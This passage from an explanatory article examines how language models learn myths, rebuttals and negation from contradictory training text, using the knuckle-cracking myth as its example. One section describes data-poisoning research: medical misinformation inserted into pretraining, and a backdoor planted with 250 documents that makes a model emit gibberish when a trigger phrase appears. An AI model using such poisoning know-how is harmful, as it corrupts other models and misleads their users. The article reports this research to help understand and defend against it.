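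change in share retained ≈ −*a* × log(*t*₂ / *t*₁)

The model therefore lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. In the 7-billion-parameter model, halfway through the stages tested, *a* for exact wording was 0.25 with identical passages and 0.21 with paraphrased ones. Identical copies gave a larger boost at first, but the gains were similar by the end of the experiment.

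From this, Chang and colleagues hypothesize that a fact must appear with some minimum frequency for a model to learn it. If the fact is so rare that the model loses everything it gained from one exposure before the next, further training would never make it recallable. This would explain why models are poor at obscure facts. A widely repeated myth would appear well above any such minimum frequency.

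Later work has complicated parts of this account. Chang and colleagues found that the bigger OLMo model gained more from each exposure to a fact, but that the gain didn't grow as pretraining progressed. Zucchet and colleagues, who regularly changed the training text, found that facts about new people became easier to learn as training went on. The two findings could be compatible, since most of the OLMo versions had probably developed their mechanisms for recalling facts long before the new facts were inserted. The youngest version of the smallest OLMo learned erratically, which would fit a model that hadn't finished developing those mechanisms.

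Zucchet and colleagues also found that forgetting can be much more abrupt in fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned a pretrained model on biographies of new people, its recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped only partly. Fine-tuning on a myth may therefore disturb a model's other knowledge in ways that pretraining on the same myth wouldn't. This is a reason for caution about the many experiments that use fine-tuning as a substitute for pretraining.

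A model probably has enough capacity to store a popular claim. A later paper (2024) in *Physics of Language Models*, the series that includes the biography experiments, estimates that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. Recording one city out of 1,000 possibilities takes about ten bits, or five parameters. By the same estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

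### Words that merely appear together

A model can also answer correctly without storing a fact in any useful sense. If "Canada" and "Ottawa" often appear in the same documents, "Ottawa" is a good guess for many questions about Canada. This kind of guess fails when a wrong answer appears with the subject more often than the right one.

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, found that models sometimes prefer a word that often appears with a subject over the right answer. They tested models trained on the Pile, a public text collection in which they could count how often words appeared together. GPT-J, the largest of these models, answered that the film *La Promesse* was created in France. The film's title appeared with "France" in 3,420 documents and with "Belgium", the right answer, in 87. In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the model preferred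 a word that appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. This share rose to 95% when the subject and right answer were among the pairs that appeared together least often. Larger models made fewer errors overall but still did worse on rare pairs.

Kang and Choi also tried a method without a language model, which always chose the plausible answer that appeared most often with the subject. It got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J. This doesn't prove that GPT-J works the same way. Some pairs are frequent partly because they are true, so a model that had properly learned the facts would also do best on frequent pairs.

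Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, tested whether models learn facts or only which words appear together. They fine-tuned models on invented countries, their capitals, and the animal each capital is famous for, stating every fact in ten wordings. The models then answered direct questions perfectly. But when a question required two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 got only 38.8% right. The models had learned which words appear together but little about how they are related, so they were about as likely to name the capital after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after the same words without "not".

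Other models trained on text that never directly stated the country's capital. A passage listed several cities, each with a colour, and then gave the colour of the country's capital. To predict such text, a model has to work out which city is the capital. After this training, Llama 3 answered 92.5% of the two-step questions.

This result is less encouraging than the 96.6% from the biographies, although both experiments used varied wording. Allen-Zhu and Li asked only for single facts, which was also the easy task in this experiment. They also trained their models from scratch, while Zhang, Li and Wu fine-tuned pretrained models on a few dozen facts. Most comments that repeat the knuckle myth state it outright, as the first kind of text did. A model that had learned only from such comments might name arthritis when asked about knuckle cracking, but fail to mention it when writing a leaflet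 for pianists.

### From correlation to cause

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many documents in real training data mention both the subject and the answer of a trivia question, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

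On a second set of questions, people who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models' pattern, which suggests that rare facts are not simply harder. The researchers then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents they had counted for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many documents before the removal and hardly changed on those with few, where it was already poor.

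This is good evidence that the documents caused the right answers, but weaker evidence about how much each further document adds, because the second run removed all of them at once. Removing them also cut the training text by about 30%, so the second model trained for fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. The counts are also rough. In a manual check of 300 documents, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. For the knuckle myth, the same method would count every document that mentions both knuckle cracking and arthritis, including those that deny any connection.

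Retraining is too expensive to repeat for every question. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimated causes without it. They drew a diagram of what they assumed to influence what, and then compared cases that were alike in the other influences. If *X* is the suspected cause (here, that a word is the subject's most frequent companion), *Y* is the model's answer, and *Z* is everything that might affect both, the estimate is

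P(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *Z* = *z*) × P(*Z* = *z*), summed over all values *z*

Elazar and colleagues estimated how deliberately changing the training text would affect the answers of BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words. Making a word the one that appears most often with the subject raised its chance of being the answer by about 19 percentage points, while including the exact sentence raised it by only 3. One model still answered "France" when asked to complete "Paris is not the capital of". The percentage estimates assume that the causal diagram behind them includes everything that matters, which the researchers call a strong and untestable assumption.

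Tracing a single answer to the text behind it is harder still. Influence functions estimate how one training example affected one answer, and were the most popular approach when Elazar and colleagues wrote their paper. They cite a test from the same year by Akyürek and colleagues, which found that existing methods could not reliably trace facts to their sources. Where the training text is public, searching for the wording of an answer will find documents that contain the claim, but won't show which of them the answer depends on. An answer that repeats a popular myth may not depend on any single document. If every exposure adds a little, as the OLMo experiment suggests, thousands of comments contribute to the answer, and removing any one of them would change almost nothing.

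### How few documents can matter

A single comment hardly affects a model, but a small number of documents can. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced a small part of the Pile with false medical articles and trained models on the result. When 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation made up 0.001% of the training tokens (one million of 100 billion), the models produced 4.8% more harmful content, according to figures quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. These models scored as well on standard medical tests as models trained on the unaltered text.

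The experiment measured how much harmful medical text the models wrote. This measure covers many false claims at once and doesn't show how firmly a model held any one of them. The increase was also modest. Still, the experiment resembles the case of a myth more closely than most, because the models learned false statements during pretraining, from ordinary prose in a collection that also contained a large amount of medical research.

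In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could be trained to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its prompt and behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 altered documents in the training data. The models did not learn the behaviour from 100 documents, but models of every size learned it from 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest's, so the result depended much more on the number of documents than on their share of the text. In a related experiment, further training on ordinary text slowly weakened the learned behaviour.

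This result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the threshold that Chang and colleagues proposed. The largest model saw about a billion tokens of other text between one altered document and the next, roughly twenty times as many as the smallest, yet it learned the behaviour just as well. Larger models learn more from each exposure, which could make up for the longer gaps. But Souly and colleagues also trained models of the same size on half or twice the usual amount of text, and this made little difference either.

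The experiment doesn't show that 250 comments are enough to make a model believe that knuckle cracking causes arthritis. The phrase in the experiment had no other meaning in the training text, so nothing else there influenced the model's response to it. "Cracking your knuckles" already appears in many documents, with different continuations, and new comments have to shift the probabilities set by all of that text. The experiment is a closer comparison for claims about subjects that few people have written about, where a few hundred documents might have a large effect.

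## What a model learns when the text contradicts itself

Suppose that the words "Cracking your knuckles" occur many times in a training set, and that the writers go on to assert the myth in some places and deny it in others. If nothing earlier in the text shows which version is coming, the model has to give the same probabilities every time. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the myth follows, and *p* the probability that the model gives it. If each version counts as a single token, the average loss is

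average loss = −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

The slope of this curve, −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), is zero only where *p* = *q*, and the loss rises on both sides of that point, so frequency matching minimizes the loss. When 60% of the text asserts the myth, the loss is 0.673 at a probability of 0.60, 0.693 at 0.50 and 0.984 at 0.90. A model that gave the myth a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss at the first denial. The same result holds for more than two versions, and separately for each context the model can tell apart.

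### Sixty assertions and forty denials

In a constructed set of 100 comments, 60 assert the myth and 40 deny it. Thirty of the denials quote the myth first, as in "You say cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis." The myth's wording therefore occurs 90 times and the denial's wording 40 times.

A model that learns the quoting frame, here the words "You say", distinguishes two contexts. The myth always follows inside a quotation, but outside one it follows in 60 of 100 cases, so the model gives it a probability of 60% there. A model that ignores the frame and counts bare strings has a single context with 130 cases, and gives the myth 90/130, or 69%. The total loss over all 130 cases is about 67 for the model that uses the frame and 80 for the one that doesn't. Training therefore favors using the frame, but a model may learn to do so only partly,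 depending on what it learns from denials in general.

Models do sometimes merge contexts that they ought to keep apart. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) examines pairs of statements that share most of their wording but differ in a detail that changes the right answer. When one statement of a pair is much more common, models tend to give its answer for both. The error rate *R* grew with the logarithm of relative popularity *P*, the number of times more common the popular statement was:

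*R* = α log(*P* / *P*c)

Here α and *P*c are constants fitted to the results. The error rate therefore rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in the imbalance. It also rose with model size. A short framing phrase before a familiar myth could be the kind of detail that gets lost.

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the one who recorded for Warner Bros. and was not associated with the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton, possibly because his name occurs with the record label more often. To test the effect of frequency, the researchers invented 50 pairs of people who shared several facts, and varied how often a shared fact appeared with one person rather than the other during further training. In all three models, preference shifted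 towards the person with whom the fact had appeared more often. On a scale based on log-probabilities, the size of the shift went from 0.01 to 0.56 in one model but only from 0.002 to 0.06 in another. The researchers trained only the last four blocks of layers in each model, so ordinary pretraining may produce a different pattern.

### From probabilities to answers

If a model gives the myth a probability of 60%, how often it repeats the myth depends on how the software picks the answer. If the software draws answers at random according to their probabilities, the model repeats the myth about 60% of the time. If it always takes the most probable answer, which is called greedy decoding, the model repeats the myth every time.

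Greedy decoding can also favour true answers. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, on paragraphs that simulated writers produced about fictional people and places. Each writer was wrong about a fixed share of the facts, and the errors were random and independent. With 100 writers who were each right 20% of the time, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. Sampling from the model's own probabilities was about as accurate as the writers. On a typical fact, about 20 writers gave the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the right answer was the most common. *Transcendence* (2024) describes the same effect in chess, where a model trained on many players' games can outplay all of them because their individual mistakes cancel out.

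A majority vote can filter out errors if people make different mistakes. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case the vote returns the misconception. Whether contradictory text misleads a model may therefore depend on how often people make the same mistake, as well as on the total number of mistakes.

### Scattered and coherent errors

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch only on mathematics problems. The main training set had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, they were coherent: every problem of a given type contained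 the same mistake, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

Researchers usually measure a model's preference by comparing the right answer with one wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this comparison favours the truth whenever the error can take several forms. Suppose that a model matches frequencies and gives the right answer a probability of 0.50. It cannot predict which of ten possible errors will appear, so it gives each of them 0.05. Against any one error, the right answer holds 0.50/0.55, or 91%, although the model gives as much probability to error as to truth. To avoid this, Krestnikov adds up every wrong answer that the program generating the errors could have produced:

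share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false*ᵢ*))

On this measure, a model that only matches frequencies scores 50%, however many forms the error can take.

At 86 million parameters, the right answer received 59.0% of the probability against random errors. Against only the error that appeared in the training text, it received 77.6%, and it was more probable than that error in 87.4% of pairs. So these simpler measures overstate the truth's advantage by a factor of three to four. A separate training set, in which each problem had only one solution, right or wrong, gave 59.4%.

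When the wrong solutions shared a coherent error, the models gave the correct solution the higher probability 48.8% of the time. The wrong solutions were slightly shorter, which raises their probability, but the figure was still 49.3% among problems with solutions of equal length. When correct and consistently wrong solutions were equally frequent, these models had no measurable preference for the correct mathematics. The result was similar for ordinary prose. Krestnikov trained models on a mixture of original Wikipedia paragraphs and altered copies, for example with every "France" changed to "Japan", and the models gave the original the higher probability in only 46 to 49% of pairs.

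The right answer's advantage over random errors is less reliable in smaller models. On the main training set, models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters gave the right answer between 18.6% and 44.1% of the probability. Part of this shortfall comes from the measure, since even a 3.5-million-parameter model trained without wrong answers gave about a third of the probability to errors that never occurred in its training text. On the separate training set, the advantage appeared in models with at least 12 million parameters.

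Some errors vary from case to case but are still predictable. Krestnikov tested these with larger models on problems that averaged about 17.5 possible wrong answers each, and changed only how the wrong answer in the training text was chosen. The table gives the results at 474 million parameters.

| How the training text chose the wrong answer | Share held by the right answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
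| From the last digit of one number in the problem | 43.4% |
| From the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| From the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| From all the numbers, a pattern the model never learned | 54.8% |
| By one fixed rule, with a single possible wrong answer | 49.9% |
| No wrong answers in the training text | 97.2% |

When one digit determined the error, the model could learn the pattern, and the share of the right answer fell below 50%. It stayed between 43 and 45% in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. The models still favoured the right answer over the particular error in the training text, giving it a 65.1% share in that comparison, and the rest of the lost probability went to other possible errors. They may have become less confident in their arithmetic rather than learned the false pattern, but Krestnikov could not separate the two explanations from the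 saved results.

### When falsehoods are in the majority

Krestnikov also varied the proportions of right and wrong solutions, using a model with 3.5 million parameters. The model gave the wrong answer the higher probability in 72% of pairs when coherent errors made up 60% of the solutions, in 85% when they made up 70%, and in 90% when they made up 80%. Because these figures count pairs rather than measure the probability of the wrong answer, a model that matched frequencies perfectly would reach 100% as soon as errors had any majority. The lower figures presumably reflect the small model's imprecision. Since a coherent error takes only one form, dividing the probability between several wrong answers cannot explain the result.

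Random errors do less damage, even when they outnumber correct solutions. When the text contained four different random errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model assigned a probability of 36.1% to the right answer, well above its 20% share of the text. So falsehoods that differ from one another can outnumber the truth without any one of them becoming the model's most likely answer.

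The effect also appears in the text that models generate. Under greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on coherent errors. This test somewhat favors correct answers when errors are random, for the same reason as in the experiment with fictional writers, but it is still relevant because users see answers rather than probabilities. The models solved none of the multi-step arithmetic problems in either case.

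### Withdrawn claims and the limits of arithmetic

An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper explained these results by compression. Storing many unrelated errors takes more information than storing one rule, so training should favour the truth more strongly as the false alternative gets more complicated. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that the preference grows with the complexity of the false alternative, because the two experiments designed to support it measured something else.

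One experiment compared training text that used one false rule per type of problem with text that chose between several. With two rules instead of one, the right answer beat the wrong one in 79% of pairs, up from 47%, but only because the model split the probability of error between two wrong answers. The right answer's share against all errors together stayed at 48%. In the other experiment, the false rule added a number from a table of 1 to 64 entries. As the table grew, the right answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against the error in the training text, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% against all possible errors.

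Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that models prefer coherent errors to the truth and that they prefer the truth to random errors at every size. The apparent preference for coherent errors was due to the shorter solutions. Compression remains a possible interpretation, but the experiments do not measure it.

One result suggests that not every consistent falsehood does as well as the truth at equal frequency. With a single entry in the table, the false rule is entirely consistent, yet the right answer's share was 55.6%, above the 50% that frequency matching predicts. This rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has not tested an explanation for the difference.

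Arithmetic is also a limited stand-in for folk belief. A model can learn a few rules from some arithmetic problems and use them to solve thousands of others, but no comparable rule would let it work out that knuckle cracking doesn't cause arthritis. For isolated facts like this, truth may therefore have less of an advantage over scattered errors, or none.

However, a large language model has other knowledge that could count against a myth, such as what causes arthritis, whereas these models were trained only on mathematics. Krestnikov's paper contains a hint that such connections matter. When the problems included further steps that checked the results of a coherent mistake, the models favored the right answer in 60 to 71% of pairs. That test relied only on paired comparisons, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiments also kept style and format the same for right and wrong solutions.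 Real texts differ in both, and Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Formality is Favored* that models learn more readily from formal writing.

### Facts without a rule

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on facts that don't follow from any rule. Each example consisted of two unrelated statements, in the manner of one about the capital of France and one about Churchill's nationality. In a share ρ of the examples both statements were correct, and in the rest both had random answers. A model that ignores the opening statement can only match frequencies on the one that follows:

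P(correct answer) = ρ + (1 − ρ) / *N*

where *N* is the number of possible answers. With ρ = 0.6 and 100 possible answers, this gives 0.604.

The opening statement is a clue, however. If it is false, the next answer is random too. A model that uses this clue perfectly can lower its average loss, when there are very many possible answers, by

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

For ρ = 0.6 this is 0.673, the same as the minimum loss in the example of 60 assertions and 40 denials. In both cases the loss comes from uncertainty about which kind of text comes next.

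The models were slow to use the clue. In the main experiment, where 99% of the examples were true, they learned the correct answers within about 1,000 training steps and gave them a probability close to 1 even after a false statement. They began to lower that probability only after about 7,500 steps, around the time a probe on their internal activity could first distinguish true from false examples. Llama 3 8B, which had ordinary pretraining, also responded to such clues, giving the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones.

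This would help with myths only if real text contained similar clues. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a collection of news articles in which events labelled false occurred together about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so the pattern mainly shows that denied events cluster, which is weak evidence that falsehoods do. People in comment threads also often answer a false statement with a true one, so a falsehood is a less reliable sign of what follows than it was in the experiment.

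In this experiment, the "correct" answer was just the one that appeared most often with a subject. If a myth is more common than its correction, the same process could lead a model to represent the myth as true and the correction as false.

### Where conflicting facts sit inside a model

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) found that when two versions of a fact are equally common, a model stores both rather than keeping one and losing the other. They fine-tuned four existing models, with 1.2 to 4 billion parameters, on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that disagreed about their university or employer. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on only one biography per person.

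When prompted with the start of a disputed biography, GPT-2 XL assigned the two versions average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41. The other three models assigned each version between 0.34 and 0.40. The two figures were nearly equal in every model, as frequency matching predicts. The comparison models, trained on only one version, assigned it between 0.60 and 0.66.

Which version a model chose often depended on the wording of the prompt. The researchers tried five wordings for each disputed fact. In GPT-2 XL, each version was the top answer to at least one wording for 49% of the people. In the other models, this was true for 65 to 69%.

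To locate the conflict, Pham and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that turns a model's internal state at each layer into next-token probabilities. A language model's prediction usually becomes more definite as text passes through its layers. Through most of the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, this happened at the same pace in the model with conflicting facts as in the comparison model. From about layer 40, the comparison model's prediction continued towards a single answer, while the other model's became less definite as probability moved to competing answers. The other models tested also showed this pattern in their last few layers.

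The researchers then tried to switch the answer by copying internal activity from the comparison model into the conflicted one. Replacing the output of a single attention layer worked in 21 to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Replacing 30 selected attention heads, which are smaller units within these layers, worked in 68 to 98% of cases. The selected heads came from different layers.

These interventions were much less effective on facts about real people and events. The team tested these with DynamicQA, a set of questions whose answers are stable, change over time or depend on viewpoint, and trained models on original and altered versions of the accompanying passages. Replacing a single layer switched the answer in only 14 to 43% of cases, and replacing 30 heads did so in 35 to 61%. Pham and colleagues suggest that the original pretraining text had already mentioned both answers in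 many ways the researchers couldn't control, so fewer heads supported only one of them. A real myth is probably more like these facts than like the invented biographies.

Pham and colleagues found no set of attention heads that settled conflicts in general. Heads that mattered in at least half of the conflicts switched the answer in at most 52% of cases for invented people and 29% for real-world facts. They think it more likely that separate parts of the model retrieve each version, and that the prompt determines which signal is stronger. They offer this account tentatively because they examined only attention heads, and a finer search might still find a shared mechanism. Fine-tuning also took the models through the biographies 20 to 40 times, which may store a conflict differently from pretraining.

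Research on DynamicQA also examines facts that people really dispute. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes measuring conflict in a model's stored knowledge by semantic entropy, which is high when repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. According to Pham and colleagues, the original DynamicQA study found that models were more uncertain about disputable facts than about settled ones. This fits the idea that contradictory training text leaves competing answers in the model, although disputed facts may also differ from settled ones in other ways.

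### What this suggests about myths

None of these experiments used a real myth with its rebuttals, so applying them to comment threads is an inference. Myths often resemble Krestnikov's coherent errors. For example, people who repeat the knuckle myth nearly all name the same cause and the same disease. If such myths behave like coherent errors, a model trained on the comments should give the myth a probability roughly in proportion to how often it appears, and the truth would not have the advantage it has over scattered errors.

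Poor rebuttals, by contrast, often disagree with each other. In another set of 100 comments, 40 might say that cracking knuckles causes arthritis and 60 might dispute it. Suppose 20 of those 60 say it does nothing, 20 say it only releases gas, 10 say it stretches the ligaments and 10 say it causes swelling but no arthritis. If a user asks what knuckle cracking does to the joints, a model that matches these frequencies gives arthritis a probability of 40% and every other answer 20% or less. Under greedy decoding it repeats the myth, even though most commenters rejected it. The scattering of answers, which favored the truth in Krestnikov's experiments, favors the myth here.

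The result reverses if the user asks whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis. All 60 critics agree that the answer is no, so the model gives "no" a 60% probability and rejects the myth. A model trained on such comments could answer the direct question correctly but still bring up arthritis when asked an open question about hand care.

How often this happens depends on how varied real rebuttals are. Many only deny the myth, so they don't contradict each other, but they also don't give the model another answer to an open question. Myths can vary too. For example, some people say that knuckle cracking makes the fingers thicker or weakens the grip. To test the inference, a researcher would need to count the comments on each side and the different accounts each side gives, then ask the trained model both kinds of question.

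## What a model learns from a rebuttal

Pretraining trains a model to predict rebuttals in the same way as myths, so what it can learn from a rebuttal depends on the wording and the text before it. Two replies that seem equally clear to a reader can train a model to make very different predictions.

### Four rebuttals, token by token

The table compares three rebuttals from the constructed thread with a version of the bare denial that quotes the myth first.

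| Rebuttal | What it mainly trains the model to predict | Later question it could help with |
|---|---|---|
| "No, it doesn't." | "No" at the start of a reply to such a post | Is this post right? |
| "You say cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. It doesn't." | The myth after "You say", then a denial | Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis? |
| "It doesn't cause arthritis. The pop comes from gas bubbles in the joint fluid …" | A denial, then gas bubbles as the source of the pop | What makes the noise? |
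| "There is a 2011 study of 215 people … The knuckle crackers had no more arthritis in their hands than anyone else." | A study and its result | Is there any evidence that cracking is harmful? |

Suppose the bare denial "No, it doesn't" follows the myth in the same document, and the model assigns a probability of 0.05 to "No", 0.70 to the comma, 0.50 to "it" and 0.80 to "doesn't". The losses are 3.00, 0.36, 0.69 and 0.22, so about 70% of the total comes from "No". Most of the rest comes from predicting grammar. The model learns from the comment that people object to posts like this one, which could help if a user pastes the post and asks for a reply.

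A denial that quotes the myth makes clear which claim it rejects, but it also trains the model to write "arthritis" after "cracking your knuckles causes". The model can reduce this effect by learning that "You say" introduces a claim the writer may reject, as in the earlier example of 60 assertions and 40 denials.

Denials have another weakness, which is that the training loss has no term that directly lowers the probability of a false continuation. Probabilities add up to 1, so "arthritis" becomes less likely at some point in a sentence only if other tokens become more likely there. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.02 to "causes" after "Cracking your knuckles", and 0.50 to "arthritis" after "Cracking your knuckles causes". Comments that say "Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" raise the probability of "does" and lower that of "causes". They contain no example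 of what comes after "causes", so they don't directly train the model to change the 0.50. A user who asks what knuckle cracking causes has already supplied that word, and arthritis may still be the most likely answer.

A replacement fact can give the model an alternative to the myth. If many people write that cracking your knuckles releases gas in the joint, the model can learn to give that answer when asked what the habit does. The comment in the thread does this imperfectly because its subject is clear only from the posts above it. The comment also trains the model to repeat a weak reason.

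The comment about the study gives the best reason to reject the myth, but it also puts knuckle crackers and arthritis in the same sentence again. A model that learns mainly which words occur together could learn from it that knuckle cracking causes arthritis.

All this follows from the training rule for single sentences. Real training could turn out better or worse, because the model uses the same weights for every prediction, so an update from one sentence also changes its predictions for similar ones. How much a denial helps depends on what the model has learned about the word "not".

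### Learning "not" from text

Early tests were discouraging. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) gave the older model BERT the prompts "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" to complete. BERT ranked "fly" first for both.

They then trained BERT from scratch on artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. The adjectives came in opposite pairs, so that anything described as good was also not bad. The text included both kinds of sentence for most subjects but only one kind for the rest, and the model had to infer the other. BERT's accuracy was about 0.9 on sentences from the training text but only 0.2 on the ones it had to infer. It had memorized the denials without learning what followed from them. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT to label sentences as true or false, it classified every test sentence correctly.

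Kassner and Schütze suspected that pretrained models handled negation badly because negated sentences are much rarer than positive ones. But training on text that balanced the two didn't solve the problem, and negation isn't especially rare. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, cite an estimate that about 25% of English sentences contain it. They suspect that pretraining itself doesn't model negation well enough.

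Current models are far more capable than BERT, but they still make this kind of mistake. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, gave eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the first question correctly, it gave the same answer to the second 37 to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because few people ask such questions and a model might take the "not" for a mistake.

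The open models in the test repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it, which is the more relevant finding for myths. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces similar errors to later layers, which override a "not" that the model has registered correctly with familiar associations. If this also happens while a model trains on rebuttals, denials would work least well against the myths that have appeared most often in its training data.

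### Text that warns against its own content

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested whether a warning stops a model from learning the content that comes with it, in this case computer code with security flaws. Enkhbayar fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on several sets of text, each mixed with ordinary code. In one set, the flawed code appeared as if it were correct. In another, it was labeled with warnings not to use it. The trained models then wrote code for new tasks in which such flaws could occur.

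| Training text | Outputs containing the flaws |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 16.7% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |
| Mentions of such flaws in fiction, news and similar text | 23.3% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Flawed code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Flawed code without warnings | 83.3% |

The warnings made no statistically significant difference, but the test was probably too small to detect a moderate one. The paper doesn't report the number of outputs per condition. All six percentages are consistent with 30 outputs per condition, which would mean 23 flawed outputs with warnings and 25 without. At that size, a rough 95% interval for the change in the rate of flawed outputs runs from a reduction of 27 percentage points to an increase of 13. The result is better evidence that a model can learn content despite a warning than that warnings have no effect.

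Every output from the model trained on warnings also contained the warning. The model had learned the whole pattern, a label followed by flawed code. The label does little to make the code safer, since the flaw still works if someone runs it, but a rebuttal attached to a myth is important. A model that writes "People say cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, but it doesn't" has repeated the myth and rejected it, and a count of outputs that contain the myth would not show the rejection.

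Enkhbayar concludes that the result occurs because the model represents describing a flaw and committing it in the same way. The analysis used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. One feature, associated with running code, reached a strength of 150 to 180 when the model wrote flawed code, with or without a warning, and stayed below 20 for safe code.

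This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Both kinds of output contained the same sort of code, so a feature that responds to the code should be active in both, even in a model that processed the warning perfectly. The internal analysis also used a different model, a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma.

The findings also call for caution because this is a single-author study of small models, and the rates it reports before any intervention vary widely between experiments. The rate starts at 7% in one test of prompts, while in a test that suppressed internal features it stayed at 88%. The paper doesn't explain the gap.

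The warnings in this study are most like the denial that quotes the myth. As the study describes them, they showed the model what to avoid without a safe version beside it. Descriptions of security flaws without the code did much less harm, but a critic of a myth can't easily copy that approach, because it is hard to discuss a short false claim without stating it.

The kind of denial may also matter. In an informal fine-tuning experiment posted on a forum in 2026, simply stating that the following document was false did little to stop a model from believing invented claims. It believed them significantly less when a credible expert disputed them at about the same length, or when the text named a known fiction writer as the document's author. After a reader objected that the experiment used only one claim, the experimenter agreed that the difference came largely from phrasing and from the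 model learning to disbelieve that particular fact. The difference could therefore arise simply because a denial works better when it mentions the subject of the claim than when it applies a general label, so the experiment doesn't show that models give weight to expertise.

### Training on the reply

Training on labelled falsehoods can also make a model more accurate. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose "model immunization", which means fine-tuning a model on false claims paired with corrections. They mixed 1,611 claims about politics, health and science that fact-checkers had rejected with 30,609 ordinary questions and true answers, so about 5% of the examples were corrections.

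They tested four chat models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test that includes the knuckle-cracking question, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. The models also rejected 76.0% of 200 false claims that weren't in the training set, up from 45.8%. Some of this skill carried over to new subjects. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims.

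These gains are hard to interpret without a test on true claims. A model that rejected everything would score 100% on rejection, and general scepticism also helps on TruthfulQA, where many questions invite a popular falsehood. Raza and colleagues warn that a model might refuse to discuss vaccines at all, but they do not report measuring this. They also compared the trained models with the originals rather than with models fine-tuned only on the true answers, so part of the improvement could come from fine-tuning in general.

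Even so, there is a good reason to expect better results from this method than from warnings in raw text. It trains the model to answer a false claim with a correction. In pretraining, the model has to predict the claim as well. The difference can be written as a loss in which each token has a weight *m*:

loss = −Σ *mᵢ* ln p(tokenᵢ | preceding text)

In ordinary pretraining, *m* is 1 for every token. In fine-tuning on conversations, developers commonly mask the user's message by setting *m* to 0 for those tokens and keeping it at 1 for the reply. If they masked the first sentence of "You say cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. It doesn't", the model would still use that sentence to predict the second, but training would no longer reward it for writing the myth.

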